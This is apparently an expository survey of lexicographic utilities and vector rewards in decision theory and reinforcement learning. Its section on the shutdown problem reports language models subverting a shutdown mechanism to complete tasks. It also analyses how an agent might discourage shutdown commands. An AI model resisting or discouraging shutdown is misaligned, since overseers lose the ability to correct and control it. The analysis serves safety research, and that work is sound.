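
M ≻ ε † + (1−ε) L

for all lotteries L and M over safe outcomes and every ε above 0 and up to 1. L may be the best safe lottery and M the worst. M is still better if L comes with a one-in-a-billion chance of the accident.

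This violates continuity, just as refusing every gamble does in the penny example. If one safe lottery L is better than another, M, the mixture αL + (1−α)† is worse than M for every α below 1 but better at α = 1. If the courier were indifferent among all safe outcomes, continuity would hold, and the probability of avoiding the accident would serve as a scalar utility. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore also assume that at least two safe outcomes differ in value.

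### The two coordinates

We can describe any lottery by its probability of safety α and the lottery L that it gives in the safe case. Suppose a second lottery has a lower probability of safety β and gives M in the safe case. Both give the catastrophe † with probability at least 1−α. If we remove this common part, the first lottery becomes L for certain, and the second becomes a mixture of M and † in which † has probability 1 − β/α. L is better than this mixture by Safety First, so the first lottery is better than the second by independence. If α = β > 0, the same step leaves a choice between L and M.

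So the probability of safety comes first, and the safe lotteries break ties. Since continuity holds among safe lotteries, they have a scalar utility v. Shakerinava and colleagues give each safe outcome o the vector (0, v(o)) and the catastrophe the vector (−1, 0). Taking expected values gives

u = (α − 1, α v(L)).

The first coordinate is the probability of safety minus one. The second is the probability of safety times the expected utility in the safe case.

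| Option | Probability of safety | Value if safe | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.90 | 50 | (−0.10, 45) |
| Cautious | 0.95 | 1 | (−0.05, 0.95) |

The cautious option is better, and it would still be better if the risky one were worth 50 million.

Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second coordinate in words as the expected utility given safety, which would be 50 and 1 here, but their formula multiplies this by the probability of safety, which gives 45 and 0.95. Omitting this weight would not change the ranking, because the second coordinate matters only between lotteries with the same α, but it would make the utility nonlinear. With the weight, an even chance of the two options has a second coordinate of 22.975, the average of 45 and 0.95. Without it, the second coordinate is 22.975/0.925, or about 24.8, whereas the average of 50 and 1 is 25.5.

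### Building the utility from single events

Adding memorylessness gives a rule for trajectories. Every event e has a number r(e), and every nonterminal event also has a positive multiplier γ(e). If e is a catastrophe, u(e·τ) = (−1, 0). If e is terminal but safe, u(e·τ) = (0, r(e)). For all other events,

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)).

For a single trajectory, u₁(τ) is 0 if the continuation is safe and −1 otherwise, so the factor 1 + u₁(τ) keeps the reward when the continuation is safe and removes it when it isn't. When we average over a lottery, this factor becomes the probability that the continuation is safe.

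Suppose the courier faces a 5% chance of a fatal accident and a continuation worth 10 otherwise. The utility of this lottery is (−0.05, 9.5). An event with a reward of 4 and a multiplier of 0.9 comes first. The first coordinate stays at −0.05, and the second becomes

0.95 × 4 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 12.35.

We can check this directly: the safe case is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, and multiplying by 0.95 gives 12.35. If the step itself also carries a 2% chance of an accident, averaging gives a first coordinate of 0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × (−0.05) = −0.069 and a second of 0.98 × 12.35 = 12.103.

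The rule is a special case of the one with reward vectors and matrices. Every trajectory has a utility of either (−1, 0) or (0, x) for some number x, and putting a nonterminal event in front must give another vector of this kind. The event on its own has a first coordinate of 0 or −1. Putting it before a catastrophe must lower that coordinate, since the matrix has a positive diagonal, so the coordinate has to fall from 0 to −1. The upper diagonal entry is therefore 1. The result must be exactly (−1, 0), so the entry below the diagonal has to cancel the event's reward. The matrix is

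Γ(e) = [1 0; r(e) γ(e)].

Both the matrix and the reward vector (0, r(e)) contain the same number r(e).

This derivation assumes that the empty trajectory is safe, a condition missing from the published theorem. The empty trajectory is not safe in one of the examples that Shakerinava and colleagues use to motivate vectors. Suppose the courier's first priority is to deliver the parcel and the second is to do it quickly. Every trajectory without a delivery is then equally bad, including the empty one. These preferences satisfy Safety First and memorylessness, but a minute of riding is catastrophic on its own and acceptable if a delivery follows, so it fits none of the three cases. The general form can still represent these preferences. Let a delivery be terminal with a reward of (1, 0), and let a minute of riding have a reward of (0, 0) and the matrix [1 0; −1 1]. A delivery after n minutes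 then has a utility of (1, −n), and n minutes without a delivery have a utility of (0, 0).

### All catastrophes are equally bad

If a fatal accident follows an event with a reward of 1,000, the rule gives (−1, 0), the same utility as the accident alone. Rewards before the accident don't affect the utility, so an accident on the courier's first day is as bad as one after thirty happy years.

This follows from the axioms. Suppose an accident after thirty years were better than one on the first day. It would not be exactly as bad as †, so it would count as safe, and preferences among safe lotteries must satisfy continuity. But by memorylessness, the courier would be just as unwilling to risk an accident after thirty years as on the first day. Preferences among supposedly safe lotteries would then have the same jump, which violates continuity.

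One catastrophe also can't be worse than another. If † is an accident that kills one person, an accident that kills two can't be worse, because the axiom makes † worse than every outcome that isn't equally bad. If † is the accident that kills two, then the accident that kills one counts as safe, and continuity makes a small enough chance of it acceptable in exchange for better pay.

Someone can give safety absolute priority without accepting any of this. The first coordinate could count deaths, so that two deaths have a utility of (−2, 0). It could also discount later accidents. If every safe step multiplies it by 0.99, an accident 69 steps away is about half as bad as one now, but avoiding it still takes priority over pay. These preferences violate Safety First, although they fit the general two-coordinate form.

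The lack of a discount on catastrophe matters most when a process can run forever. A careless courier with a 10% daily chance of a fatal accident and a careful one with a one-in-a-million daily chance will both almost certainly have a fatal accident eventually. If rewards add up or have a fixed discount, and we value an endless trajectory by the limit of its utilities, both policies are worth (−1, 0), so they are equally good. Comparing the policies over the first n days, for each n, would still favour the careful courier.

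### Can tiny differences in risk decide everything?

Under Safety First, rewards affect a choice only when the options are exactly equally safe. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the model with a four-step planning problem in which leaving certain cells carries a 0.1 chance of catastrophe. From one cell, the best policy goes left because it is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the policy goes right for the reward. Such ties are easy to arrange in a diagram, but on real roads one route will almost always be slightly safer. The courier must take that route even if it adds ten hours and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in a billion. If no two options are ever equally safe, the probability of safety alone would select the same policies as the two-dimensional reward.

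In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) raises this objection against every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. Such a theory might forbid any chance of violating the higher value, as Safety First does, but Huemer replies that almost every action has some chance of almost every result. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. Huemer argues that if even the smallest chance of a masterpiece took priority, all charitable money should go to finding and training artists rather than relieving poverty. The theory might instead give the higher value absolute priority only when its violation is certain, but then the priority would almost never apply.

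Vectors do solve a related problem. Suppose a doctor must choose between three medicines that would all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, points out that if death has a utility of minus infinity, all three choices have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory can't rank them. If death instead has a utility of (−1, 0), the first coordinates of the expected utilities are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor should choose the third medicine. But Smith also considers a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If the drive has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone, the vector theory requires leaving the friend in pain, and would do so however many friends the drive could help.

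Some people accept such conclusions for severe harms. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses absolute priorities to formulate a precautionary rule for dangers such as catastrophic climate change. Shakerinava and colleagues make the narrower claim that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where goals can't be traded off, and they acknowledge that this may be uncommon in practice.

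Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a probability p of it has weight pW, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. This restores continuity and again allows a scalar utility with a large penalty. It also means that enough headaches are worse than a death, which defenders of absolute priority deny.

### Ignoring risks below a threshold

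Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that theories with absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Smith describes the proposal as using vector utilities but leaving outcomes out of the decision problem if their probability is below some threshold. With a threshold of one in 5 million, the drive to the pharmacy counts as safe. Smith instead keeps the unlikely outcomes in the model and has the decision rule ignore them, so the rule can take one into account again if new evidence makes it more likely.

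Smith gives an example in which a threshold seems to permit too much. One pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The chance of picking the poisoned pill is below the threshold, so handing a random pill to a friend with a headache appears permissible. The verdict also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we distinguish them by which pill the friend receives, every outcome has a probability of one in 10 million, and ignoring them all leaves nothing to evaluate. Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

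Small risks also add up. If someone hands out the whole pile to 10 million people, the risk from each handover is below the threshold, but one person will certainly die. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk, over millions of trials they will almost certainly punish someone innocent. If the threshold applies to the whole series instead, the evidence needed to convict one defendant depends on how many people the courts have already convicted.

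A threshold for each potential victim avoids this result, but Huemer shows that it leads to worse ones. Suppose the permitted risk is 10%, and either of two tactics would end a war and save many times more people than it kills. The first is to shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent noncombatant. The second is to let a computer pick one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it. The rule forbids the shooting because the risk to that man exceeds 10%, but it permits destroying a city because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10%.

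Thresholds also conflict with at least one of the axioms. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a fixed level for each objective except the last, and gains above that level bring no benefit. Suppose this level is a 99% probability of safety, and consider three lotteries.

| Lottery | Probability of safety | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| L | 99.2% | 10 |
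| M | 100% | 5 |
| N | 98.4% | 0 |

L is better than M because both are safe enough and L has the higher reward. But an even chance of L or N has a 98.8% probability of safety, while an even chance of M or N has 99.2%. Only the second mixture reaches the required level, so it is better. Mixing both lotteries with N reverses the preference, which violates independence.

### How slack makes indifference intransitive

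Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider strict priority too rigid because it rules out trades such as accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. Their algorithm first computes the best achievable value for the most important objective. It then keeps every action that falls short of this value by no more than a permitted amount, called slack, and chooses among those actions by the next objective.

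Small losses at each step could add up, so Wray and colleagues limit the loss from a single action to (1−γ)δ, where γ is the discount and δ the total slack. If every step loses this much, the discounted losses add up to δ. With a discount of 0.9 and a total slack of 10 seconds, each action may lose at most 1 second. Wray and colleagues tested the algorithm on road maps of parts of ten cities, using a car that can drive itself on main roads. An attentive driver wanted to save time but allowed a slack of 10 seconds to use main roads more. A tired driver's first priority was to avoid the effort of manual driving.

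Slack is also useful because estimated values almost never tie exactly. The algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a small slack when it moves from one objective to the next. Skalse and colleagues define slack for whole policies, as how far a policy's value can fall below the best value among the policies still allowed.

If we read slack as a statement about preferences, it conflicts with transitivity. Suppose the courier treats two risks as equal when they differ by at most 1 percentage point, and then chooses between the options by reward.

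| Route | Chance of an accident | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 1 |
| B | 1.8% | 2 |
| C | 2.6% | 3 |

On risk alone, A is as good as B and B is as good as C, but A is better than C because their risks differ by 1.6 points, so indifference is intransitive. With the rewards included, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. This cycle makes the courier vulnerable to a money pump.

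The algorithm of Wray and colleagues avoids the cycle by measuring slack from the best available option. If all three routes are open, it keeps A and B and picks B. But if A closes, it keeps B and C and picks C. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is open, even though the courier doesn't take A in either case, so no fixed ranking of the three routes can explain both choices.

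Rounding the risks to whole percentage points would restore transitivity, but a risk of 1.49% would then count as 1% and a risk of 1.51% as 2%, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points could outweigh any reward. Hausner's theorem explains why such repairs fail. If safety has absolute priority in a linear lexicographic utility, even arbitrarily small differences in risk must outweigh any difference in reward. Anyone who wants to ignore those small differences has to accept a finite exchange rate between safety and reward or violate completeness, transitivity or independence.

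### Absolute priority for a shutdown command

The case for absolute priority may be stronger if an agent can satisfy the most important requirement with near certainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies absolute priority to the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the command, and otherwise does its work well. Utilities are non-Archimedean when some differences are infinitely larger than others, as in a lexicographic order. The paper cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

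In their model, the agent chooses both whether to shut down and how to do its tasks. They require that it never block a shutdown the human has commanded or cause one the human hasn't. They also require that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task be independent of each other. From this independence, they derive a utility that is the sum of a value for the shutdown decision and a value for the task. The shutdown value must depend on the human's command, because shutting down should be better than staying on only when the human has commanded it.

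The simplest such utility gives the agent a bonus for obeying. Suppose tasks are worth between 0 and 10. A bonus of 25 is enough for two tasks, since disobeying can gain at most 20. With three tasks, disobeying can gain 30. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite one would make all obedient actions equally good, however badly the agent did its work. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use the vector

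(1 if the agent obeys and 0 otherwise, total value of the tasks).

Obedience then comes first however many tasks there are, and the agent still prefers to do them well. Unlike under Safety First, disobedient outcomes aren't all equally bad, because the tasks still count after disobedience.

Benavoli and colleagues consider lexicographic utilities necessary for AI safety, given their main assumptions of utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning. The bonus argument also works only if the possible gain from disobeying has no upper limit. If an agent faces one task per step and discounts by 0.9, the total gain in the example can't exceed 100, so a bonus of 101 is enough to outweigh it.

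The model also takes the human's command as given. Suppose an agent could act earlier to make a shutdown command less likely. It would get a 1 in the first coordinate for obeying whichever command came, so its choice would depend on the value of the tasks. If it would complete more tasks by continuing to run, it would have a reason to discourage the shutdown command, which the shutdown problem was meant to rule out.

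Uncertainty also creates a difficulty. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always risks a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an aircraft's autopilot. They also assume that people make errors in their preferences about tasks but not about shutdown. But if the agent isn't certain that its shutdown mechanism will work, the first coordinate becomes a probability of obeying. The agent should then keep testing the mechanism instead of doing its tasks, as long as each test makes failure even slightly less likely.

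## Best policies when rewards are compared lexicographically

A reward vector and a matrix for each event determine how good every policy is, but finding the best policy is a separate problem. With scalar rewards and multipliers below 1, every finite decision process has a stationary policy that is uniformly optimal, meaning best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this result to lexicographic MDPs by splitting the vector problem into ordinary scalar problems, one for each priority level.

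### Solving one priority level at a time

Suppose a courier cares first about delivering medicines and second about pay, and works between a depot and a clinic.

| State | Action | Reward | Matrix | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | errand | (0, 10) | [0.5 0; 0 0.5] | depot |
| Depot | ride | (0, 2) | [0.5 0; 0 0.5] | clinic |
| Depot | sign a bonus contract, then ride | (0, 0) | [0.5 0; 1 0.5] | clinic |
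| Clinic | deliver | (3, 1) | [0.5 0; 0 0.5] | depot |

We first ignore pay. The clinic is worth 3 plus half the value of the depot, and the depot is worth half the value of the clinic if the courier rides to the clinic, so the clinic is worth 4 and the depot 2. An errand is worth only 1, half the value of the depot, because it leaves the courier at the depot, so we discard it even though it pays best. Riding is worth 2 with or without the contract, so both of those actions remain.

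The 1 in the contract's matrix adds the first coordinate, medicines, of everything that follows to the courier's pay. This amount would normally depend on later choices, but every policy that uses only the remaining actions is worth 4 on medicines from the clinic onwards, so we can add it to the reward as a constant. Signing then has a second reward of 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, compared with 2 for riding without a contract.

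The remaining problem is an ordinary scalar one. If the courier always signs, the depot is worth 4 plus half the value of the clinic, and the clinic is worth 1 plus half the value of the depot, so the depot is worth 6 and the clinic 4. Riding once without a contract would be worth only 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 at the depot, so the courier should always sign. The best utilities are (2, 6) from the depot and (4, 4) from the clinic. If we had forgotten to add the constant, we would have chosen to ride without a contract.

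With more priority levels, we repeat these steps. At level k, the reward for an event e that leads to state s′ is

rₖ(e) + Γₖ₁(e) V₁(s′) + … + Γₖ,ₖ₋₁(e) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where V₁, …, Vₖ₋₁ are the best values already found for the higher levels. We solve this scalar problem with the remaining actions and discard those that are not best.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite lexicographic MDP whose matrices all have diagonal entries below 1, a stationary policy is uniformly optimal exactly when it uses only actions that survive every level. At least one action survives in each state, so choosing one per state gives a deterministic, uniformly optimal policy. Constrained MDPs, which put limits on some expected totals, may have no such policy.

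### What the condition on the multipliers does

As with scalar rewards, multipliers below 1 make the distant future count for less and less, so a policy that uses only the remaining actions can't lose value by postponing a reward forever. The policy therefore achieves the best value of the first coordinate. The same argument applies to each later coordinate. Entries below the diagonal can be as large as we like, because they multiply values we have already fixed.

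The condition excludes the two-dimensional safety reward from the same paper, because every nonterminal event there has a first multiplier of exactly 1. The paper's planning example ends after four steps, so we can solve it by working backwards from the last step, whatever the multipliers are. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the safety reward for processes that may run forever.

### Discarding actions still works for avoiding a catastrophe

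Let p(s) be the lowest probability of a catastrophe that policies can achieve or approach from state s. We keep the actions that don't raise this probability. If the courier uses only these actions for n steps, then

p(s) = (chance of a catastrophe within n steps) + (expected remaining risk after n steps).

The remaining risk can't be negative, so the chance of a catastrophe within n steps is at most p(s) for every n. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is therefore also at most p(s), so every policy that uses only the remaining actions is as safe as possible, even with a multiplier of 1.

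We can treat the risk as fixed in the second problem. The reward for an event that leads to s′ becomes (1 − p(s′)) r(e), the original reward times the chance that the rest is safe. If the second multipliers are below 1, this is an ordinary discounted problem, and the theorem's conclusion holds for the safety reward after all.

Suppose a courier at a café can take the main road, with a reward of 20 and a 2% risk of a fatal accident, or a safe lane with a reward of 5. Either choice ends the process. The courier can also wait safely, with a reward of 0 and a second multiplier of 0.9. We discard the main road because the other two actions carry no risk. Taking the lane at once is worth 5 and taking it after one wait is worth 4.5, so the courier should go at once. If the lane is closed, only waiting remains, so the courier should stay at the café forever. Waiting forever has a utility of (0, 0),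 which is better than the main road's (−0.02, 19.6).

### For reaching a goal, there may be no best policy

Now suppose the courier's first priority is to deliver a parcel eventually, and the second is to spend time in the café. Waiting has a reward of (0, 1), and its multipliers for the two coordinates are 1 and 0.9. Going has a reward of (1, 0) and ends the process.

| Policy | Utility |
|---|---|
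| Go at once | (1, 0) |
| Wait once, then go | (1, 1) |
| Wait twice, then go | (1, 1.9) |
| Wait ten times, then go | (1, 6.51) |
| Wait forever | (0, 10) |

A longer fixed delay always beats a shorter one, but waiting forever is the worst policy in the table. Randomising doesn't produce a best policy either. If a policy is certain to go eventually, its second coordinate is below 10, so a long enough fixed delay beats it. If it has any chance of waiting forever, its first coordinate is below 1, so any fixed delay beats it. No policy is therefore best, even though the courier chooses in only one state, between two actions.

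The procedure fails here because going and waiting are both worth 1 on the first coordinate: a courier who waits can still go later. We therefore keep both actions, and the second coordinate favours waiting every time. The value of a future delivery is still 1 after each wait, but the courier never makes the delivery. Endless postponement would be harmless if the first coordinate only penalised a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would never happen.

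There may be no best policy even if the courier's second priority is to save time. If the second coordinate of the reward is −1 for waiting and 0 for going, the courier should go at once. But if the reward for going is (1, −20), the second coordinate of the return is −20 for going at once, −19 after one wait and −18.1 after two. It keeps rising towards −10 with each further wait, so again there is no best policy.

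Setting the first multiplier for waiting to 0.99 would restore a best policy, because even one wait would lower the first coordinate from 1 to 0.99. But it would also change the courier's preferences, since no amount of café time could then justify any delay. A deadline restores a best policy without changing those preferences. With ten steps available, the courier should wait nine times and then go. The right action then depends on how many steps are left, so the state has to include that number.

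Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the fundamental properties of optimal policies don't rely on continuity. Giving up absolute priority wouldn't create an optimal policy, at least in this example. If a delivery is worth 100 units of café time, waiting n times and then going is worth 100 + 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which still rises with every delay. Their conclusion requires multipliers below 1, a fixed number of steps, or a first coordinate, like safety, that endless postponement doesn't lower.

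### Half of independence is enough when the number of steps is fixed

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, showed that an optimal policy can exist under even weaker axioms. They consider processes with finitely many actions and observations and a fixed number of steps, in which the probabilities may depend on the whole history. A policy is optimal if it is best from every history that can occur. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy one direction of independence:

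if A ≿ B, then αA + (1−α)C ≿ αB + (1−α)C.

The proof works backwards from the last step, where the decision maker picks the best of finitely many actions after each history. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of such histories. Replacing any continuation in the mixture with a better one can't make the mixture worse, so the decision maker can settle the later choices first and then compare the actions. Full independence also requires the converse of this replacement condition.

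One of their examples concerns unacceptable risk. Suppose a courier prefers a break to continuing when both are safe, but judges any lottery with some chance of a fatal accident only by that chance. If we add a 1% chance of such an accident to both options, the courier becomes indifferent. This satisfies the one-way condition, because the break is still at least as good. It violates the converse, because continuing is now also at least as good as the break, which it wasn't before. No linear utility represents these preferences, not even a lexicographic one, but an optimal policy exists.

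Without the one-way condition, there may be no best policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with an example, adapted here to the courier. Suppose more breaks are better in lotteries where the first ride is certain to be fast, and fewer breaks are better in all other lotteries. At the depot, a jam is still possible, so the best plan has no breaks, but after a fast ride the best plan has one break. No policy is best from both points, even though the ranking is complete and transitive.

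The theorem fails without a fixed number of steps. The courier who keeps putting off the delivery satisfies independence in both directions and still has no best policy. The theorem also allows policies to use the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a policy with limited memory can be optimal exactly when, at each step, all the histories it can't tell apart share a best action. Memorylessness and the Markov property guarantee this condition for policies that remember only the current state and the number of steps left.

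### Why exact ties are hard to learn

The procedure assumes we know every value exactly, but a learning algorithm has to estimate values from experience, and lower priorities matter only when actions tie on higher ones.

Suppose two actions have true values of (5, 0) and (5, 100). The second is better, but estimates of the first coordinate might be 5.01 and 4.99. An exact comparison then picks the first action and loses 100 on the second coordinate. More data doesn't help, because the estimates still almost never tie. Adding slack, which counts nearly equal estimates as ties, solves this problem but can ignore real differences. If the true first coordinates are 5.001 and 5, the first action is better, but the algorithm might treat the two as tied. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the data needed to distinguish it from zero.

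*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) already narrowed down the actions one criterion at a time and proved that optimal stationary policies exist under certain conditions. Its proof for the lexicographic order requires each coordinate to depend only on its own future values, as with diagonal matrices. Adding the fixed values to the next reward extends the method to matrices with entries below the diagonal. The paper also noted that the usual convergence proofs fail, because they assume that a small change in the estimated values of actions changes the best value only slightly. In the example with 5 and 5, raising one estimate by 0.001 can change the lexicographic maximum from (5, 100) to (5.001, 0).

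In 2022, Skalse and colleagues added slack for single actions by allowing a tolerance τ on their estimated values. Gabor and colleagues' algorithm is the special case with τ = 0. Skalse and colleagues prove convergence to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, either all discounts are below 1 or every policy is certain to end. The courier who can wait forever does not meet the second of these conditions.

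The theorem also requires the tolerance τ to be positive but smaller than the gap between any two actions' values, for every reward and state. Taken literally, this excludes exact ties, because a tie makes the smallest gap zero. Without ties, the first reward alone determines the best policy, so the guarantee covers only cases where the other rewards are irrelevant. It would be more sensible to count only nonzero gaps, because once the estimates are accurate enough, a τ smaller than all of those gaps keeps the actions tied for best and removes the others.

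Even then, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, it is usually impossible to know the smallest gap in advance. They prove that for any tolerance τ and discount γ, the long-run loss on each of the first two rewards is at most τ/(1−γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the policy may lose up to 1 on the most important reward. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) handles unknown gaps in one-step problems by giving the learner extra information, such as a number for each objective that lies between its best and next-best values.

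Skalse and colleagues also tested their algorithms on a simulated car crossing a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions as the first priority and reaching the destination as the second. With every algorithm tested, including those used for comparison, the car collided about as often as one acting at random, but it learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. The result is worrying for someone who gives safety absolute priority, because the car got better at reaching its destination without learning to avoid collisions.

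### Bounds on what learning costs

Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, proved the first bounds on regret for this kind of problem. Regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of a lexicographically optimal policy on a given objective. In their setting, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and the learner goes through K episodes of H steps. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret on objective i is at most of the order of

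(1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹) √(d²H⁴K).

The average regret per episode therefore falls by a factor of 10 when the number of episodes grows by a factor of 100. If the linear model has error ε, the bound gains a term proportional to εdH²K, so the average regret may no longer shrink to zero.

The number λ limits how much an objective can gain for each unit lost on a more important one. Xue and colleagues use three actions, worth (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1), to show why the algorithm needs λ. The first action is best. With rough estimates, a learner can rule out the second action on the first objective, but it may not be able to rule out the third, because 4 is close to 5. On the second objective, the third action's 10 then looks clearly better than the first action's 5, so the learner discards the best action.

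To prevent this, the algorithm uses a wider margin for lower-priority objectives. If each estimate may be off by up to w, it keeps actions within 2w of the best on the first objective and within (2 + 4λ)w on the second. In the example, the third action gains 5 on the second objective for a loss of 1 on the first, so λ must be at least 5. With λ = 5 and w = 0.5, the margins are 1 and 11, and the algorithm keeps the best action. When w falls to 0.4, the first margin is 0.8, and the algorithm removes the third action.

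Near-ties on the first objective make λ large. If an action loses 0.001 on the first objective and gains 1 on the second, λ must be at least 1,000, and the bound for the second objective is about 1,000 times the bound for the first. The algorithm also requires the value of λ in advance, and Xue and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds are possible when λ is unknown.

Xue and colleagues say that the Bellman optimality equation, which sets the value of a state equal to that of its best action, fails for lexicographic rewards. If a state has two actions worth (2, 3) and (1, 4), the first is better because its first value is higher, so the state's second value is 3, even though the other action's is 4. This claim doesn't conflict with the theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues, because their procedure maximizes the second value only over actions with the highest first value.

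A policy with low regret can still be far from the top of a lexicographic ranking. A policy that loses 0.001 per episode on the first objective has little regret, but it ranks below every policy that loses nothing on that objective, regardless of how they perform on the others.

Work from 2026 applies priorities in new settings without requiring exact ties. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), an agent uses learned values to choose actions, giving the highest priority to avoiding norm violations and the lowest to reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a language model using specialist models. Several reward functions score each answer, and the specialist for the most important shortcoming supplies a correction. The method modifies that correction if it opposes a specialist with higher priority. *LPPG-RL*, by Qiu,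 Wang and colleagues, also uses projections to handle priorities, and adjusts the policy directly. Removing conflicts from each adjustment doesn't by itself guarantee a lexicographically optimal policy, because the adjustments can still lead to a policy that is only locally best.

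## When a scalar reward suffices in a known environment

A courier company that works in one town doesn't need rewards that would also be right everywhere else. The theorems about vector rewards set a higher standard, because the rewards must rank every lottery over trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the environment's probabilities play no part in their scalar theorem. The environment only determines which trajectories are possible. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that when the environment is known and fixed, a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a specific task. Whether it is enough depends on what we want the reward to do. We could want it to

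- rank all lotteries correctly, and therefore work in every environment;
- rank all policies correctly in one environment; or
- make the right policy optimal in one environment.

### Rewarding the right actions

A scalar reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal. We give a reward of 0 when the courier takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other action. Following the policy then yields a total reward of 0 from every state, and any deviation makes the total negative.

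Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the same construction for sets of policies. Some Markov reward makes exactly the policies in a set optimal from every state if and only if we can choose one or more allowed actions for each state so that the set consists of exactly the policies that use only allowed actions. If we can, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, if such a reward exists, we can take the allowed actions to be the optimal ones in each state, because whether an action is optimal in a state doesn't depend on what the policy does in other states.

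Lexicographic MDPs with multipliers below 1 meet this condition. Their uniformly optimal policies are those that use only actions that no priority level eliminates. If we reward those actions with 0 and all others with −1, the scalar-reward process has the same optimal policies as the vector-reward process.

Some simple tasks don't meet this condition. "Always go in the same direction" allows both always going left and always going right. A Markov reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in every state, so a policy that mixes them is optimal too. A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

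A drawback of this construction is that we must solve the problem before we can write down the reward. Bowling and colleagues object more generally to defining goals as behaviour, because the agent then only has to compute how to carry out a policy that someone has already chosen.

### How large a penalty has to be

A large penalty can produce the right policy even if we don't know that policy in advance. Suppose a finite lexicographic MDP has two coordinates with the same discount γ < 1. We replace the reward vector (r₁, r₂) with the scalar λr₁ + r₂, where λ > 0. If r₁ is −1 for a fatal accident and 0 otherwise, λ is the penalty for a fatal accident. A policy with value (V₁, V₂) then has the scalar value λV₁ + V₂.

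Let (V₁*, V₂*) be the lexicographically best value from some state. A policy with the same first coordinate can't have a higher second one, so it can't do better under the scalar reward either. A policy with a lower first coordinate does worse under the scalar reward exactly when

λ > (V₂ − V₂*) / (V₁* − V₁).

With n states and m actions, there are at most mⁿ deterministic stationary policies. The ratio therefore has a maximum over these policies and all starting states, and any λ above that maximum works. Policies that randomise or depend on history can't do better, because some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal in a finite discounted process with scalar rewards.

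We can find a sufficient λ without listing the policies. If r₂ varies by at most W, the second coordinates of two policies differ by at most W/(1−γ). If δ is the smallest positive amount by which a deterministic stationary policy falls short of V₁*, it is enough that

λ > W / ((1−γ) δ).

For example, if W = 10, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, any penalty above 10,000 is enough. The ratio resembles the number that Xue and colleagues' learning algorithm requires in advance, since both measure how much a policy can gain on a lower priority per unit lost on a higher one.

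The argument requires medicines and pay to have the same discount. If their discounts differ, λV₁ + V₂ is generally not the discounted total of any single reward, although rewarding the right actions still works.

Replacing the lexicographic objective with a scalar reward also requires finitely many actions. Suppose the courier can choose any speed x from 0 to 1, with a utility of (−x², x). The lexicographically best speed is 0. With a penalty λ of at least ½, the speed that maximises x − λx² is 1/(2λ). A larger penalty lowers this speed, but no finite penalty reduces it to 0. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the two approaches on a path to a target, where the penalty leads to a short cut through an unsafe region and the lexicographic objective leads around it. In a finite discounted process, a large enough penalty would also lead around the region.

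### Why the same penalty fails elsewhere

The risky and cautious options in the Safety First example have utilities of (−0.1, 45) and (−0.05, 0.95). If the courier chooses once between them, the cautious option wins when

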